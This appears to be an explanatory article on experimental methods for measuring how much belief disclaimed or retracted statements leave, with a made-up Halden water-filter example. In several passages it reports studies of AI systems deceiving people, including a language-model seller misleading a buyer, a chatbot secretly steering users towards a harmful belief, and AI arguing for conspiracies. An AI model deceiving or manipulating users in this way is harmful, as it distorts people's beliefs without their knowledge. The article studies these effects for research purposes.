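# Measuring the false impressions that disclaimed statements leave: reader experiments, delayed tests and language models as stand-in readers

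## What does it mean for a disclaimed statement to leave a false impression?

Writers often state something false without wanting anyone to believe it. Novelists do this, as do newspapers when they repeat a rumor to deny it, and language models (the AI systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT) when a user asks for a story or a mock news report. The writer usually adds a disclaimer, which is wording that asks the reader not to believe the statement, or to believe it less. Experiments by psychologists suggest that disclaimers are often only partly effective. A reader can see and understand a disclaimer and still end up somewhat more inclined to believe the statement than someone who never saw the statement at all.

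Suppose a web designer asks an assistant for a sample news item to fill an empty page. The assistant writes four sentences reporting that Halden water filters leached lead into the drinking water of several hundred homes, then adds, "Note: this story is invented." Halden is a made-up name, so readers in an experiment would have no prior opinion of the brand.

The target claim is the false or unsupported proposition that a researcher wants to test readers' belief in. In this example, it is that Halden filters leached lead. The same four sentences might also suggest other claims, such as that the company knew about the problem and kept quiet, so the researcher has to choose among them before measuring anything.

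An invented story is no evidence either way, so after the last line the reader should return to whatever they believed before, rather than conclude that Halden filters are safe. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, built this standard into their answer scale. They showed people a fake video of a man confessing to a bribe and asked whether he was guilty. They labeled the midpoint of the scale "impossible to say", as the proper answer for someone with no evidence.

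### Kinds of disclaimer

Disclaimers differ in where they stand and in what a reader can learn from them.

| Kind | Halden example | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Advance warning | "The news item below is invented." | Before reading: the claims to come have no basis |
| General hedge | "This text may be inaccurate." | Something may be wrong, but not what |
| Denial, or negated sentence | "Halden filters did not leach lead." | The target claim is false, if the writer knows |
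| Later retraction | "Correction: our report of lead in Halden filters was wrong." | The writer withdraws a claim already made |
| Fiction label | "A short story." | The writer does not offer the text as fact |

The assistant's note in the original example counts as a retraction because it follows the claim and withdraws it. Nearly the same words would be an advance warning if they appeared at the top of the page.

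A denial is the only kind of disclaimer in the table that makes a contrary claim. A reader who trusts it has reason to think it *less* likely than before that Halden filters contain lead, whereas the other kinds only remove a reason to think it likely. The fiction label is probably the least specific, because stories often include real cities, wars and companies, and a reader who sees "a short story" still has to guess which parts the writer made up.

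A vague disclaimer can reduce belief without convincing people that it applies, and it can also reduce belief in true material. In the second of Clark and Lewandowsky's three experiments, some viewers of the fake confession read a specific warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake (a video that AI has altered or generated to show something that never happened). Others read only a reminder that deepfakes exist. The reminder did not make viewers detectably more likely to think the video was fake, but it lowered their average rating of the man's guilt from 2.14 to 0.73 on a scale from –3 to +3. It also lowered the ratings given by people who watched a genuine recording of the same scene, from 2.18 to 1.49.

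Denials vary too, including in their grammar. Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004) studied the plainest form they could find, in Hebrew, where a speaker negates a concept by putting the word "no" in front of it. They expected that how people process this form would help explain why some messages are easier to negate than others.

### What a sentence suggests without stating it

So far the target claim has been something the text states outright, but it can also be something the text implies. The philosopher H. P. Grice introduced the term *implicature* for what a speaker means by saying something else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers, "I have to work." Her words don't literally mean that she isn't going, but Alan will take her to mean that. If Barb does have to work but is going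 to the party anyway, she has misled Alan without lying to him.

Some implicatures attach to ordinary words and arise in almost any context. "Some athletes smoke" normally suggests that not all of them do. "Some Halden filters passed the lead test" likewise suggests that others failed, though the sentence would still be true if every filter had passed.

A speaker can take back a conversational implicature, which philosophers call canceling it. Barb could have added that she might be able to leave work early. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) collected 271 such suggestions, each with a follow-up remark that weakens or negates it, and asked volunteers to rate on a seven-point scale how likely the suggested belief was. One item was "Some places nail them for tax", and its canceling remark was that all places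 do that now. Volunteers tended to rate a belief above their own average when the canceling remark was absent and below it when the remark was included. So people do lower their belief when a speaker gives them a reason to, but these ratings can't show whether they lower it enough, because the volunteers rated each belief after reading the sentence that suggested it, and there was no comparison group who had not read it.

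A denial can also carry an implicature, and sometimes it suggests the very thing it denies. For example, a reader who had never connected Halden with lead may see the headline "Halden Filters Do Not Leach Lead" and wonder why the newspaper printed it. Newspapers do not normally report that things are as everyone assumed, so the reader may presume that somebody had accused the company, perhaps with good reason.

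Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) described the same kind of inference for questions in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*. They argued that people who overhear a leading question infer from their knowledge of how conversation works that the questioner had some evidence for asking it, and so they treat the question itself as a sort of evidence.

The classic experiment on denials is in Gruenfeld and Wyer (1992), *Semantics and pragmatics of social influence*. Participants read statements, presented as coming from newspapers or reference books, that affirmed or denied various propositions. Reading a denial of a proposition they already assumed to be false raised their belief in it. When the denial came from a newspaper, this boomerang effect was nearly as large as the effect of a newspaper affirming the proposition, and it spread to related propositions that could support the denied one. The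 effect disappeared when the experimenters explicitly asked participants to consider what the statements implied.

In *Diana Was Not Involved in the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks!*, a later study of newspaper headlines, participants rated the plausibility of 24 statements, first with no source and then with a newspaper named as the source. The results again depended on how informative the statements were.

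Gruenfeld and Wyer's result concerns claims that readers already took to be false, where readers learn only that someone thought a denial was necessary. It does not show that denials generally backfire. But the Halden claim is plausibly one that readers already took to be false, since most people who buy a water filter assume that it does not put lead in the water.

### Why checking sentences is not enough

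For measurement purposes, a disclaimed statement leaves a false impression if reading it makes someone think the target claim is more likely to be true than they otherwise would. The size of this increase is the residual effect, which researchers estimate by comparing readers of the disclaimed text with people who never saw the claim. Inspecting the text alone therefore can't show whether it leaves a false impression.

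A fact-checker going through the Halden item sentence by sentence would find the four sentences about lead unsupported and the fifth, which calls the story invented, true. These verdicts would be the same whether every reader dismissed the story or half of them stopped buying Halden filters. The item would pass under a rule that a disclaimer excuses the sentences it covers, and every novel would fail without one, but in neither case would the fact-checker look at how readers responded.

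The check also errs in the other direction, by missing false impressions that true sentences leave. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation that a message encourages and the one that the evidence warrants, whether or not the individual statements are true. One of Yi's examples is a post with accurate figures on changes in a US poverty measure under two presidents. It encourages readers to credit Donald Trump's policies with reducing poverty and blame Joe Biden's for raising it, but gives little attention to the pandemic and the temporary relief programs that changed the figures. Yi assembled 2,216 public messages that fact-checkers had examined and identified a main misleading mechanism in 2,052 of them. In about a sixth of those (330), the main mechanism was outright fabrication or alteration. The largest group (509) encouraged a conclusion that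 the evidence did not support.

These shares describe claims that fact-checkers had chosen to check, so they are no guide to how ordinary text misleads. What a message encourages readers to conclude may also differ from what they do conclude. In Yi's dataset, a language model drafted the likely interpretation of each message and human annotators checked it. This gives an informed judgment about readers, but identifying a false impression in the sense used here would require asking the readers themselves.

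Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, similarly criticize measures of deception in AI dialogue, most of which look at the form of a statement and ignore its effect on the listener. In one of their set-ups, a model plays a seller trying to persuade a buyer to see a house. For the older measures, a second model judges whether each of the seller's remarks is false, or how deceptive it seems. Their own measure, belief misalignment, is an estimate after each remark of how far the buyer's beliefs about the house are from the truth. It agreed more closely with human judgments of deception than any of the older measures they tried. This is encouraging for the idea of measuring beliefs, but the buyer in these dialogues was also a language model, and the people in the study judged how deceptive the dialogues were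 rather than reporting what they themselves had come to believe.

An audit of chat assistants by a team at Microsoft suggests some caution about relying on a more careful reading of the text instead. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) wrote a detailed rubric for deception that covers what an assistant implies as well as what it states, and had language models grade 120 conversations against it. The share of these conversations that passed ranged from 80% under one grader to 95% under another. Two graders whose pass rates were only two percentage points apart disagreed about 26 of the 120 conversations. Even when a rubric lists misleading implication as a fault, graders can disagree widely about what counts as misleading.

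### Three outcomes for the reader

Suppose people who read the Halden item with its closing note believe the target claim slightly more, on average, than people who never saw the item. Several quite different effects on individual readers could produce that difference.

One reader may skim past the disclaimer, stop before reaching it, or not realize that it covers the whole item. For this reader, the text is an ordinary false report. A second reader understands the disclaimer, fully discounts the text, and has the same view of Halden as someone who never read it. A third understands the disclaimer and could repeat it if asked, but is influenced by the text anyway. When the disclaimer is a retraction, psychologists call this last pattern the continued influence effect.

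The average alone cannot tell these apart. If one reader in five missed the note and the rest discounted fully, the group would still show some leftover belief, and a larger typeface might cure it. If everyone read the note and most were still influenced, a larger typeface would do nothing. So a study has to ask two things: what the reader believes about the target claim, and what the reader took the disclaimer to mean. (Some readers will notice a disclaimer, understand it and simply not believe it. They belong with none of the three, and a good questionnaire picks them out.)

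Clark and Lewandowsky asked both questions. In their first experiment, 75 people watched the fake confession after a specific warning, and 100 watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. Of the 75, only 52 said afterwards they thought the video was a deepfake. Those 52 had accepted the disclaimer, but their average rating of the man's guilt was still 0.87, against –0.40 among the people who could not hear the confession. When asked to explain their answers, 28 of the 52 relied on what he had said in the video.

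This looks like the third outcome, in more than half of the people who could have shown it. But that number is uncertain for two reasons. The 52 people were grouped by what they believed, so they may differ from the comparison group in other ways. The official and the scandal were also fictional, so some participants may have been reporting what was true in the story. Clark and Lewandowsky saw no sign of this in the written explanations, but say they can't rule it out.

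### Disclaimers as a safeguard for AI

Developers and lawmakers now rely heavily on disclaimers. Developers of chat assistants commonly display a general notice that answers may contain mistakes, and assistants attach notes like the Halden one to invented material. Clark and Lewandowsky point to Article 50 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires those who use AI to produce deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. In their view, such rules assume, often tacitly, that people who know where a piece of content came from can disregard it if they wish.

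If readers behave like the second reader above, the assumption holds, and a disclaimer makes an invented report about Halden harmless to anyone who reads it to the end. If many behave like the third, an assistant can write every disclaimer carefully and still change what people believe about a company, a medicine or a candidate.

Researchers can test whether a disclaimed statement leaves a false impression in three ways. In an immediate experiment, they randomly assign people to read the claim with a disclaimer, read it without one, or not read it at all, then ask right away what they believe. In a delayed test, they ask again days or weeks later. If readers remember the claim but have forgotten the disclaimer, the claim can gain influence over time (the sleeper effect). The third method uses a language model to estimate what human readers would believe after reading the text. This is far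 cheaper, but it is useful only if disclaimers change the model's estimates about as much as they change people's beliefs.

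## Which comparisons show how much belief a disclaimer fails to remove?

Suppose a researcher shows several hundred people the Halden item, including its closing note, and asks them how likely it is that the filters leach lead, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer is 35. This is evidence of a false impression only if people who never saw the item would have given a lower average. Measuring the note's effect requires a second comparison, with people who read the four sentences without the note. If their average would have been 36, the note did almost nothing.

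### Four groups of readers

Researchers can make both comparisons by randomly assigning readers to different versions of the text. Each group of readers is an arm of the experiment. Because assignment is random, the arms should be alike on average before reading, so a clear difference in belief afterwards must come from the texts.

| Arm | What Halden readers see | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | A similar item about Halden that does not mention lead | To learn what people would believe anyway |
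| Claim alone | The four sentences about lead | To check that the claim persuades people when nothing undercuts it |
| Claim with disclaimer | The four sentences and the note | To measure the belief that remains |
| Denial alone | "Halden filters did not leach lead," with no earlier report | To learn what a denial does by itself |

The no-claim arm needs the most care. Reading anything about a water filter might make people think of contamination, so it is best to replace the claim and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, did this with short reports of fictional events. In one, a Tokyo football club has left a winger out of an important match. The version with the claim adds that the reason is believed to be a failed drug test, while the version without it mentions an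 expected record crowd. Later in the report, the team chairman either denies the failed test or talks about the club's hopes of winning the title. Combining these options gives all four arms, with reports of about the same length.

Asking people whether they believe a claim also tells them about it, so a direct question partly spoils the no-claim arm. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, therefore began with indirect questions, whose answers would depend on whether someone believed the claim. Their first experiment had the same four arms, with different people in each, but the no-claim arm had another weakness. Participants in the other arms read their material and were due back a week later, but about a fifth never returned. People in the no-claim arm had nothing to read, so they joined only for the final test. That arm therefore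 still included the sort of people who had dropped out of the others.

The claim-alone arm shows whether the claim convinces readers when it has no disclaimer. Without that arm, if readers of the disclaimed text believe the claim no more than readers who never saw it, the disclaimer may have worked, or the claim may never have convinced anybody. Ecker and colleagues saw this problem in their own materials. They had presented their false claims without vouching for them, so they did not expect belief to stay above the no-claim level after a correction.

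Denials need the fourth arm because a denial can make people suspicious, as Gruenfeld and Wyer found. Without that arm, a researcher can't tell lingering belief in the original report from suspicion that the denial created. An experiment by Autry and Duarte had suggested that denying something readers had never heard of ("the car was not blue") could make them more likely to rely on it. Prike and colleagues found no such effect among 276 people in their first experiment. In their second, which used rating scales, people tested right away relied on the claim less after reading only the denial than after reading neither claim nor denial (Cohen's d of 0.48, a roughly medium effect). A note like "this story is invented" can't be tested on its own in this way, because without the story it would refer to nothing.

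### Residual effect and discount rate

Write B for the mean belief in the target claim among everyone assigned to an arm, including those who skipped the disclaimer. In these terms, the residual effect is a difference between two means:

residual effect = B(claim + disclaimer) − B(no claim)

The discount rate is the share of the claim's effect that the disclaimer removed:

discount rate = [B(claim) − B(claim + disclaimer)] / [B(claim) − B(no claim)]

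Suppose mean belief in the Halden experiment is 20 with no claim, 60 with the claim alone and 35 with the claim and the note. The residual effect is 35 − 20 = 15 points. The claim alone raises belief by 40 points and the note removes 25 of them, so the discount rate is 25/40, or 62.5%.

In experiments on retractions, a retraction usually makes readers rely on a claim less, but they still rely on it more than readers who never saw it. *Vaccination against misinformation* found this pattern among readers who had received no training against misinformation.

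Both numbers are worth reporting because they can rank disclaimers differently. If a more alarming story raised belief from 20 to 90 and its disclaimer removed three quarters of that increase, the discount rate would be better than Halden's, but the residual effect, 17.5 points, would be worse. The residual effect matters most for deciding whether a text is safe to publish. The discount rate is more useful for comparing the wording of disclaimers across claims that differ in persuasiveness. It is not meaningful when the claim alone barely changed belief, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

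A denial can have a residual effect of zero and still not have undone the claim. Suppose that belief in the Halden claim is 20 among people who read nothing about lead, 12 among those who read only the denial, and 20 among those who read the claim and then the denial. The last group believes the claim no more than the first, but the claim is still influencing them, because belief was only 12 among those who read the denial alone. Prike and colleagues also compared these last two conditions. In the immediate test of their second experiment, people who had read the claim and then its denial relied on the claim more than people who had read only the denial (d = 0.37).

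### What a missing comparison costs

Many experiments on corrections have only two arms, the claim with its correction and the claim alone. This comparison can show that a correction has an effect, but *Enhancing misinformation correction* includes the criticism that it doesn't tell researchers all they need to know. Without B(no claim), they can't use the formulas above to calculate the residual effect or the discount rate, only the 25-point drop between the two arms.

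*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory study of AI disclaimers, has a more basic problem. It asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs of advice on finance, medicine and AI, and collected 378 usable sets of ratings. Each paragraph had no disclaimer, one in small type at the end, one in bold at the end, or one in a banner at the top. After each paragraph, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion.

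When there was no disclaimer, people still reported a moderate influence from one, with an average rating of 3.12. The average was 3.23 with a disclaimer in small type, 3.40 in bold and 3.26 in the banner, and the differences were not statistically significant. People who saw no disclaimer may have been thinking of one on an earlier page, or they may have picked the middle of the scale because the question made no sense. Either way, a rating of about 3 on this question isn't evidence that a disclaimer had a moderate influence. Without the no-disclaimer condition, the 3.40 for bold type would have looked like such evidence.

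The study also has the data for a better comparison, since participants rated how much they trusted each paragraph. Todkar reports an average trust rating of 3.94 out of 5 and breaks it down by subject area and by whether the paragraph used persuasive phrases, but not by disclaimer. The paper's subtitle refers to disclaimers that "create overconfidence," which would require trust to be higher with a disclaimer than without one. Instead of that comparison, the paper offers an interesting hypothesis based on comments from some participants, who took the disclaimers as a sign of honesty. But high trust may have been reasonable, because the paragraphs were general guidance in a neutral tone, with no false claim for readers to reject.

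Better-designed studies can also lack the comparison group needed to calculate a discount rate. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief. For about half of them, the chat window tagged manipulative replies and explained the chatbot's likely motive. Their beliefs moved 78% less in the chatbot's direction than the other participants' beliefs did. That figure is a discount rate only if beliefs would not have changed after a conversation with an honest chatbot, and no group had such a conversation.

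The ratings might have moved anyway. Participants chose from the topics on which their first ratings of belief and confidence had been lowest. Some very low ratings are partly due to chance, and people asked again tend to give an answer nearer their average (regression to the mean). Put the average shift without disclosures at 100 units, so that the shift with them is 22. If ratings would have drifted up by 10 units anyway, the disclosures removed 78 of 90 units, or 87%. On the other hand, an honest chatbot might have talked people out of the harmful belief. If it would have lowered ratings by 20 units, the disclosures removed 78 of 120, or 65%. The experiment is good evidence that the disclosures helped a lot, but the exact share they removed is less certain than the 78% figure suggests.

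Leaving out the no-claim arm can be reasonable. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants talked with an AI that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers omitted a no-conversation arm because earlier work with the same method had found almost no change in people who chatted with the AI about something unrelated. This is fine if the earlier result holds for the new participants and topics. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations that reduce conspiracy beliefs, includes an unrelated-conversation arm to rule out regression to the mean.

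### What should a reasonable reader believe?

The residual effect uses the no-claim arm as its baseline. That is right when readers know a story is invented, but a hedge like "this text may be inaccurate" leaves some reason to believe the claim, so a careful reader should believe it more than readers in the no-claim arm do.

Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how far above. A belief of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The reader multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the text is to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. If a plain news report that the filters leach lead is six times as likely to appear when they do as when they don't, the odds become 6 to 4, which is 60%.

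| Text | Likelihood ratio | Odds after reading | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 6 | 6 to 4 | 60% |
| Report that "may be inaccurate" | 2 | 2 to 4 | 33% |
| Story known to be invented | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The invented story has a ratio of 1 because the assistant would have written the same four sentences whether or not Halden filters contain lead, so it should leave belief at 20%. A mean of 35% is therefore 15 points too high after "this story is invented" but less than two points too high after "this text may be inaccurate," although the residual effect is 15 points in both cases. Moving from 20% to 35% requires a ratio of about 2.2, so readers of the invented story have responded roughly as though it were a hedged news report.

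These ratios are made up, and a researcher who uses this benchmark has to justify the ones they choose. For a real publisher, the researcher might be able to check how often its hedged reports turn out to be true. Averages can mislead here too. "May be inaccurate" is vague enough that half the readers could treat the report as worthless, while the other half take the hedge as routine caution. The first half would apply a ratio of 1 and stay at 20%, and the second half would apply a ratio of 4 and move to 50%. The mean would again be 35%, though no reader's belief would be close to that.

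The effect of a denial depends largely on who makes it. If the newspaper that reported the lead retracts its own story, the evidence is gone, and belief should return to about 20%. If Halden's press office denies the story and the newspaper stands by it, a reader may think the company would deny it whether or not it was true. The denial then has a ratio close to 1, and belief can reasonably stay near 60%. The experiment would show a residual effect of 40 points even though no reader had made a mistake.

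Prike and colleagues' third experiment compared denials that people in a pilot study had found easy or hard to believe. In one of the less believable denials, a city spokesperson said that the cost of a stadium had not caused a budget deficit. When participants answered in their own words, they relied on the denied claim more after the less believable denials than after no denial at all. Rating scales showed no such increase. Prike and colleagues suggest that this kind of backfire may be fully justified when the source is self-serving.

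### Asking before as well as after

In the designs described so far, each person answers once, after reading. In a pre/post design, people also rate the claim before reading. This makes the estimates more precise, because people's initial beliefs vary widely and the first rating lets the researcher adjust for much of that variation.

Researchers long worried that asking people a question before they read the text would change how they responded to it. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the designs in six experiments, found no meaningful bias, and recommended asking twice whenever possible. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated the comparison with 13,163 people and found that effects were consistently a little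 smaller when people had answered beforehand. They still recommend the pre/post design for most purposes, because the gain in precision usually outweighs this small bias.

But disclaimers may be one of the exceptions. The experiments in that debate covered subjects such as foreign aid and welfare, on which people already have views. People have no view about lead in Halden filters until they are asked, and the question itself might well create the suspicion that the experiment is meant to measure. Also, if giving a first rating makes people stick closer to it, the experiment will underestimate how much belief a disclaimed text leaves.

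*Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging* (Landrum, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports a case where questioning people beforehand mattered. The study showed one of three messages about medical cannabis to 1,545 people, some of whom had answered questions on the subject a week earlier. A message that 97% of medical scientists consider cannabis effective for chronic pain worked better than one citing "substantial evidence," but only among people who had not been questioned before. People who had been questioned were less convinced that cannabis works after reading any of the messages, including a control message that said only that research was under way. A reader who saw only the before-and-after scores might have concluded that the messages backfired. The two groups signed up at different times rather than being split at random, so part of the difference may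 come from who took part.

Small details of a study's design can also pull the second answer towards the first. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), people could revise their ratings after hearing from an AI, but the slider started at their previous answer, so leaving it there was easiest. In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, researchers measured opinions four times, using different questions each time to keep people from simply trying to be consistent.

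For an invented claim like the Halden one, it is probably safest to ask about the claim only afterwards and to use the opening questionnaire for related questions, such as how much people trust water filter companies in general. Those questions will improve precision less than a first rating of the claim would, but they don't introduce the claim early. A researcher who wants the full gain in precision can ask a random half of the participants to rate the claim beforehand and check whether doing so changes the result.

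### Varying the texts as well as the readers

The results of even a perfect experiment on the Halden item would apply only to that item. The results in *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* suggest how much the choice of story matters. Higher scores there mean more reliance on a false claim. For a story about an airplane landing, the average score was 5.89 without a retraction and 5.70 with one type of retraction. For a story about a bushfire, the same comparison gave 5.43 and 2.26. The difference between the two drops is about three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation in an estimate), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who had tested only the airplane story would have reported that the retraction was nearly useless, while someone who had tested only the bushfire story would have reported that it worked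 very well.

Adding readers doesn't reduce the error that comes from testing only a few texts. If the residual effect varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 10 points, an experiment with four texts has a standard error of 5 points (10/√4) from the choice of texts alone, however many readers it has. With 25 texts, this falls to 2 points. Danry and colleagues used 28 headlines and 28 trivia statements and had each of 1,192 people rate 20 of them, which is closer to what a general statement about disclaimers would need. The analysis then has to treat the texts as a sample, as it does the readers.

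Showing several texts to each person saves money, but one text can affect how people read the next, an effect called carryover. Someone who has just learned that one report was invented may be warier of the next. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, calculated that when each person sees two conditions in random order, the average over both rounds is off by half the difference in carryover between the two orders.

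In the Halden example, the note lowers belief by 25 points, from 60 to 35. Suppose that people who see a disclaimed report first then rate a plain report about another brand 6 points lower than they otherwise would, while people who see the plain report first are unaffected. The drop in the second round will be only 19 points, and the two rounds will average 22, which understates the note's effect. Liu and Zhang advise against relying on a statistical test for carryover because such tests often miss it. When they added an artificial carryover effect to real data, the test failed to detect it. They recommend arguing from the materials that any difference in carryover should be small, and reporting how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. Carryover doesn't affect the first round, so researchers can report that result separately.

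### How many readers are enough?

For comparing two arms, a convenient rule is that each needs about 16σ²/δ² people. Here σ is the standard deviation of individual answers and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The rule gives an 80% chance of finding a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. (The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where the two numbers come from the 5% and the 80%.)

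Answers on a 0–100 scale often have a standard deviation above 20. With σ = 25 and δ = 5, each arm needs 16 × 625/25 = 400 people, so a three-arm Halden experiment needs 1,200. For the 15-point effect in the example, 45 people per arm would be enough, but researchers rarely know beforehand that an effect will be that large. Halving δ quadruples the required number of people.

Smith and colleagues planned for a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, for which the rule gives 131 people per arm and their own calculation gave 130. Because of a miscommunication, Ecker and colleagues recruited for all four arms of their first experiment the number they had calculated for two. They later put its power at 67% rather than the intended 80%. In the Transparency Trap study, each type of disclaimer had between 86 and 99 ratings, with a standard deviation of 1.26. If the ratings are treated as independent,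 the study had a good chance of detecting only differences of about half a point or more, and the largest it observed was 0.28. Its finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that placement doesn't matter.

An experiment needs fewer people if they also rate the claim beforehand. Jordan and colleagues quote an estimate that detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 1,000 people in total if they answer only afterwards, but 200 to 600 if they also answer beforehand, depending on how closely the two answers agree. This reduction assumes that the extra questions do not drive people away, as *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out. Delayed tests lose more people, so they need larger samples from the start.

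The discount rate is harder to estimate precisely than the residual effect, because all three means used to calculate it are uncertain. With 400 people per arm, the Halden estimate of 62.5% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If the claim alone had raised belief by only 8 points instead of 40, the same discount rate would have a margin of error of about 38 points, and the experiment could hardly distinguish a poor disclaimer from a perfect one.

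Showing that a disclaimer worked takes a different kind of test. Suppose a study with 50 people per arm finds a residual effect of 4 points that is not statistically significant. It would be wrong to report that the disclaimer removed the false impression, because the study was too small to tell. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about –6 to 14 points, and 14 is nearly as bad as the original Halden result.

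An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the researcher sets the largest residual effect that would be too small to matter, say 5 points, and claims success only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between –5 and 5. With 400 people per arm, an observed effect of 1 point would pass, since the interval runs from about –2 to 4, but an effect of 3 points would fail because its interval extends to nearly 6. If a disclaimer leaves no residual effect, it has an 80% chance of passing with about 430 people per arm. The 5-point limit is a judgment about consequences, and someone testing a false claim about a medicine might reasonably insist on 2 points, which would require more than six times as many readers.

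Some psychologists use Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, for the same purpose. For the hard-to-believe denials in their third experiment, Prike and colleagues found that the rating-scale results were 8.86 times more likely if the denial had no effect than if it had one. They called this moderate evidence of no effect, which a non-significant result alone could not have provided.

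## How should readers be asked what they believe?

The formulas for the residual effect and the discount rate start from mean belief, which researchers can learn only by questioning readers. What a reader appears to believe may depend on the question. Someone may put the chance that Halden filters leach lead at 5% and, a minute later, refuse to buy one for a child. Researchers might therefore conclude that the note worked if they asked only for the probability, but that it failed if they asked only about buying a filter.

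### Five kinds of question

| Kind | Halden example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Truth rating | "Halden filters leach lead," from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true) | People use the points of the scale differently |
| Probability | "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that Halden filters leach lead?" | An answer of 50 may mean "no idea" |
| Inference question | "Would you buy this filter for a child?" | Caution and price also affect the answer |
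| Open answer | "What would you tell a friend who was about to buy one?" | Someone has to interpret what people write |
| Choice with money at stake | A bet on whether the claim is true | The researcher must be able to settle the bet |

Only answers given as probabilities can be compared with the Bayesian benchmark described earlier, because nobody can say what a rating of 3 out of 7 should become after a hedge. An "I have no idea" box beside the scale helps separate readers who don't know from those who have thought about it and settled on 50%.

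Inference questions ask about things that would follow if the claim were true. In the second experiment of *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people read 27 statements about a fictitious man named John. For some participants, one statement alleged that he had kicked his dog in the head, and for some of them, a later statement retracted it. Participants then rated how likable John was and answered seven inference questions, which gave a score from 0 to 7. The allegation alone raised that score by 4.22 points, and 0.49 remained after the retraction, so the retraction removed 88% of the effect. On the likability scale, from 1 to 7, the allegation lowered John's rating by 1.51 points and 0.31 remained, so the retraction removed 80%. The margins of error are wide enough that the difference between these percentages may be due to chance. In the other two experiments,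 which used different allegations, neither measure showed a clear effect remaining after the retraction.

Open answers let readers bring up the claim themselves, but researchers then have to score them. Mickelberg and colleagues gave 1 point for treating the allegation as true, 0.5 for mentioning it doubtfully, and 0 for leaving it out or rejecting it. Scorers should not know which text the respondent read. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) shuffled the answers into lists that hid this. Two raters scored each answer from –2 (strong disagreement with the claim) to +2 (strong agreement). They gave the same score to 69% of the answers and agreed on the direction for another 13%.

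Paying people for accuracy can give them a reason to report what they really think. Under a common payment rule, someone who states a probability p receives 1 − (1 − p)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − p² dollars if it is false. Their expected payment is highest when p equals their actual belief. A reader who thinks the Halden claim is 35% likely to be true can expect about 77 cents for saying so and 65 cents for saying 0%.

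But under this rule, readers lose little by slightly misreporting their beliefs. Saying 20% instead of 35% would cost this reader about 2 cents, although those 15 points are the whole residual effect in the Halden example. The bet also can't be settled for a made-up brand, because there is no true answer. For an invented claim about a real product, the researcher could offer people either that product or a rival plus some cash, and measure how much cash they require to choose the rival.

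### Denying a claim and still using it

A direct question about lead strongly reminds readers of the note, since the note was about the lead story. A question about buying a filter for a child reminds them less. To answer it, they picture the filter in use, and contaminated tap water may be all they know about Halden. They may never consider whether the story was true.

Hey and colleagues tried to measure the understanding of events that readers reason from. Their 435 participants read about a waterworks that had shut down because of dead fish in the river. The report blamed a drug company for dumping chemicals and later withdrew the accusation. After the accusation and again after its withdrawal, participants answered nine questions about things like the health risk of the water and the legal consequences. They could answer all nine without saying whether they believed the accusation.

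Agreement with the accusation fell on every question after the retraction. People whose answers still relied on the accusation were more likely to agree with it when tested after a 45-minute delay (a correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match).

Some participants learned who had made the accusation only after they had read it and answered the questions. Describing him as a reputable journalist or an unreliable blogger made no detectable difference to their later agreement, though it clearly did for people who were told beforehand. Readers who are given a good reason to distrust a claim can apparently still keep the conclusions they have already drawn from it, though some of these participants may just have forgotten the description during the delay.

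A reader who has discounted the story almost completely could also refuse to buy the filter without contradicting themselves. If a rival filter costs the same, a 1% chance of lead is reason enough to choose the rival. Questions that a tiny probability can settle therefore make weak beliefs look strong. A set of inference questions should include some without such lopsided stakes, such as what a laboratory would find if it tested the filter.

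### Open and closed questions on the web

Psychologists have mostly studied continued influence in the laboratory, using open questions. Online participants may not want to type answers, and closed questions, which offer fixed options, are easier to score. But the options can suggest ideas that participants would not otherwise have had. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, tested whether the choice of format affects the results.

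Participants recruited through Amazon's online labor market read a report of a warehouse fire in 15 short messages. One message implied that paint and gas cylinders in a closet had fed the fire, and some readers later saw a message saying the closet had been empty. In the open format, people typed answers to six inference questions, such as what could have caused the fumes, and coders counted how many answers blamed the paint or gas. In the closed format, for each question, people divided 10 points among four explanations, including the paint or gas.

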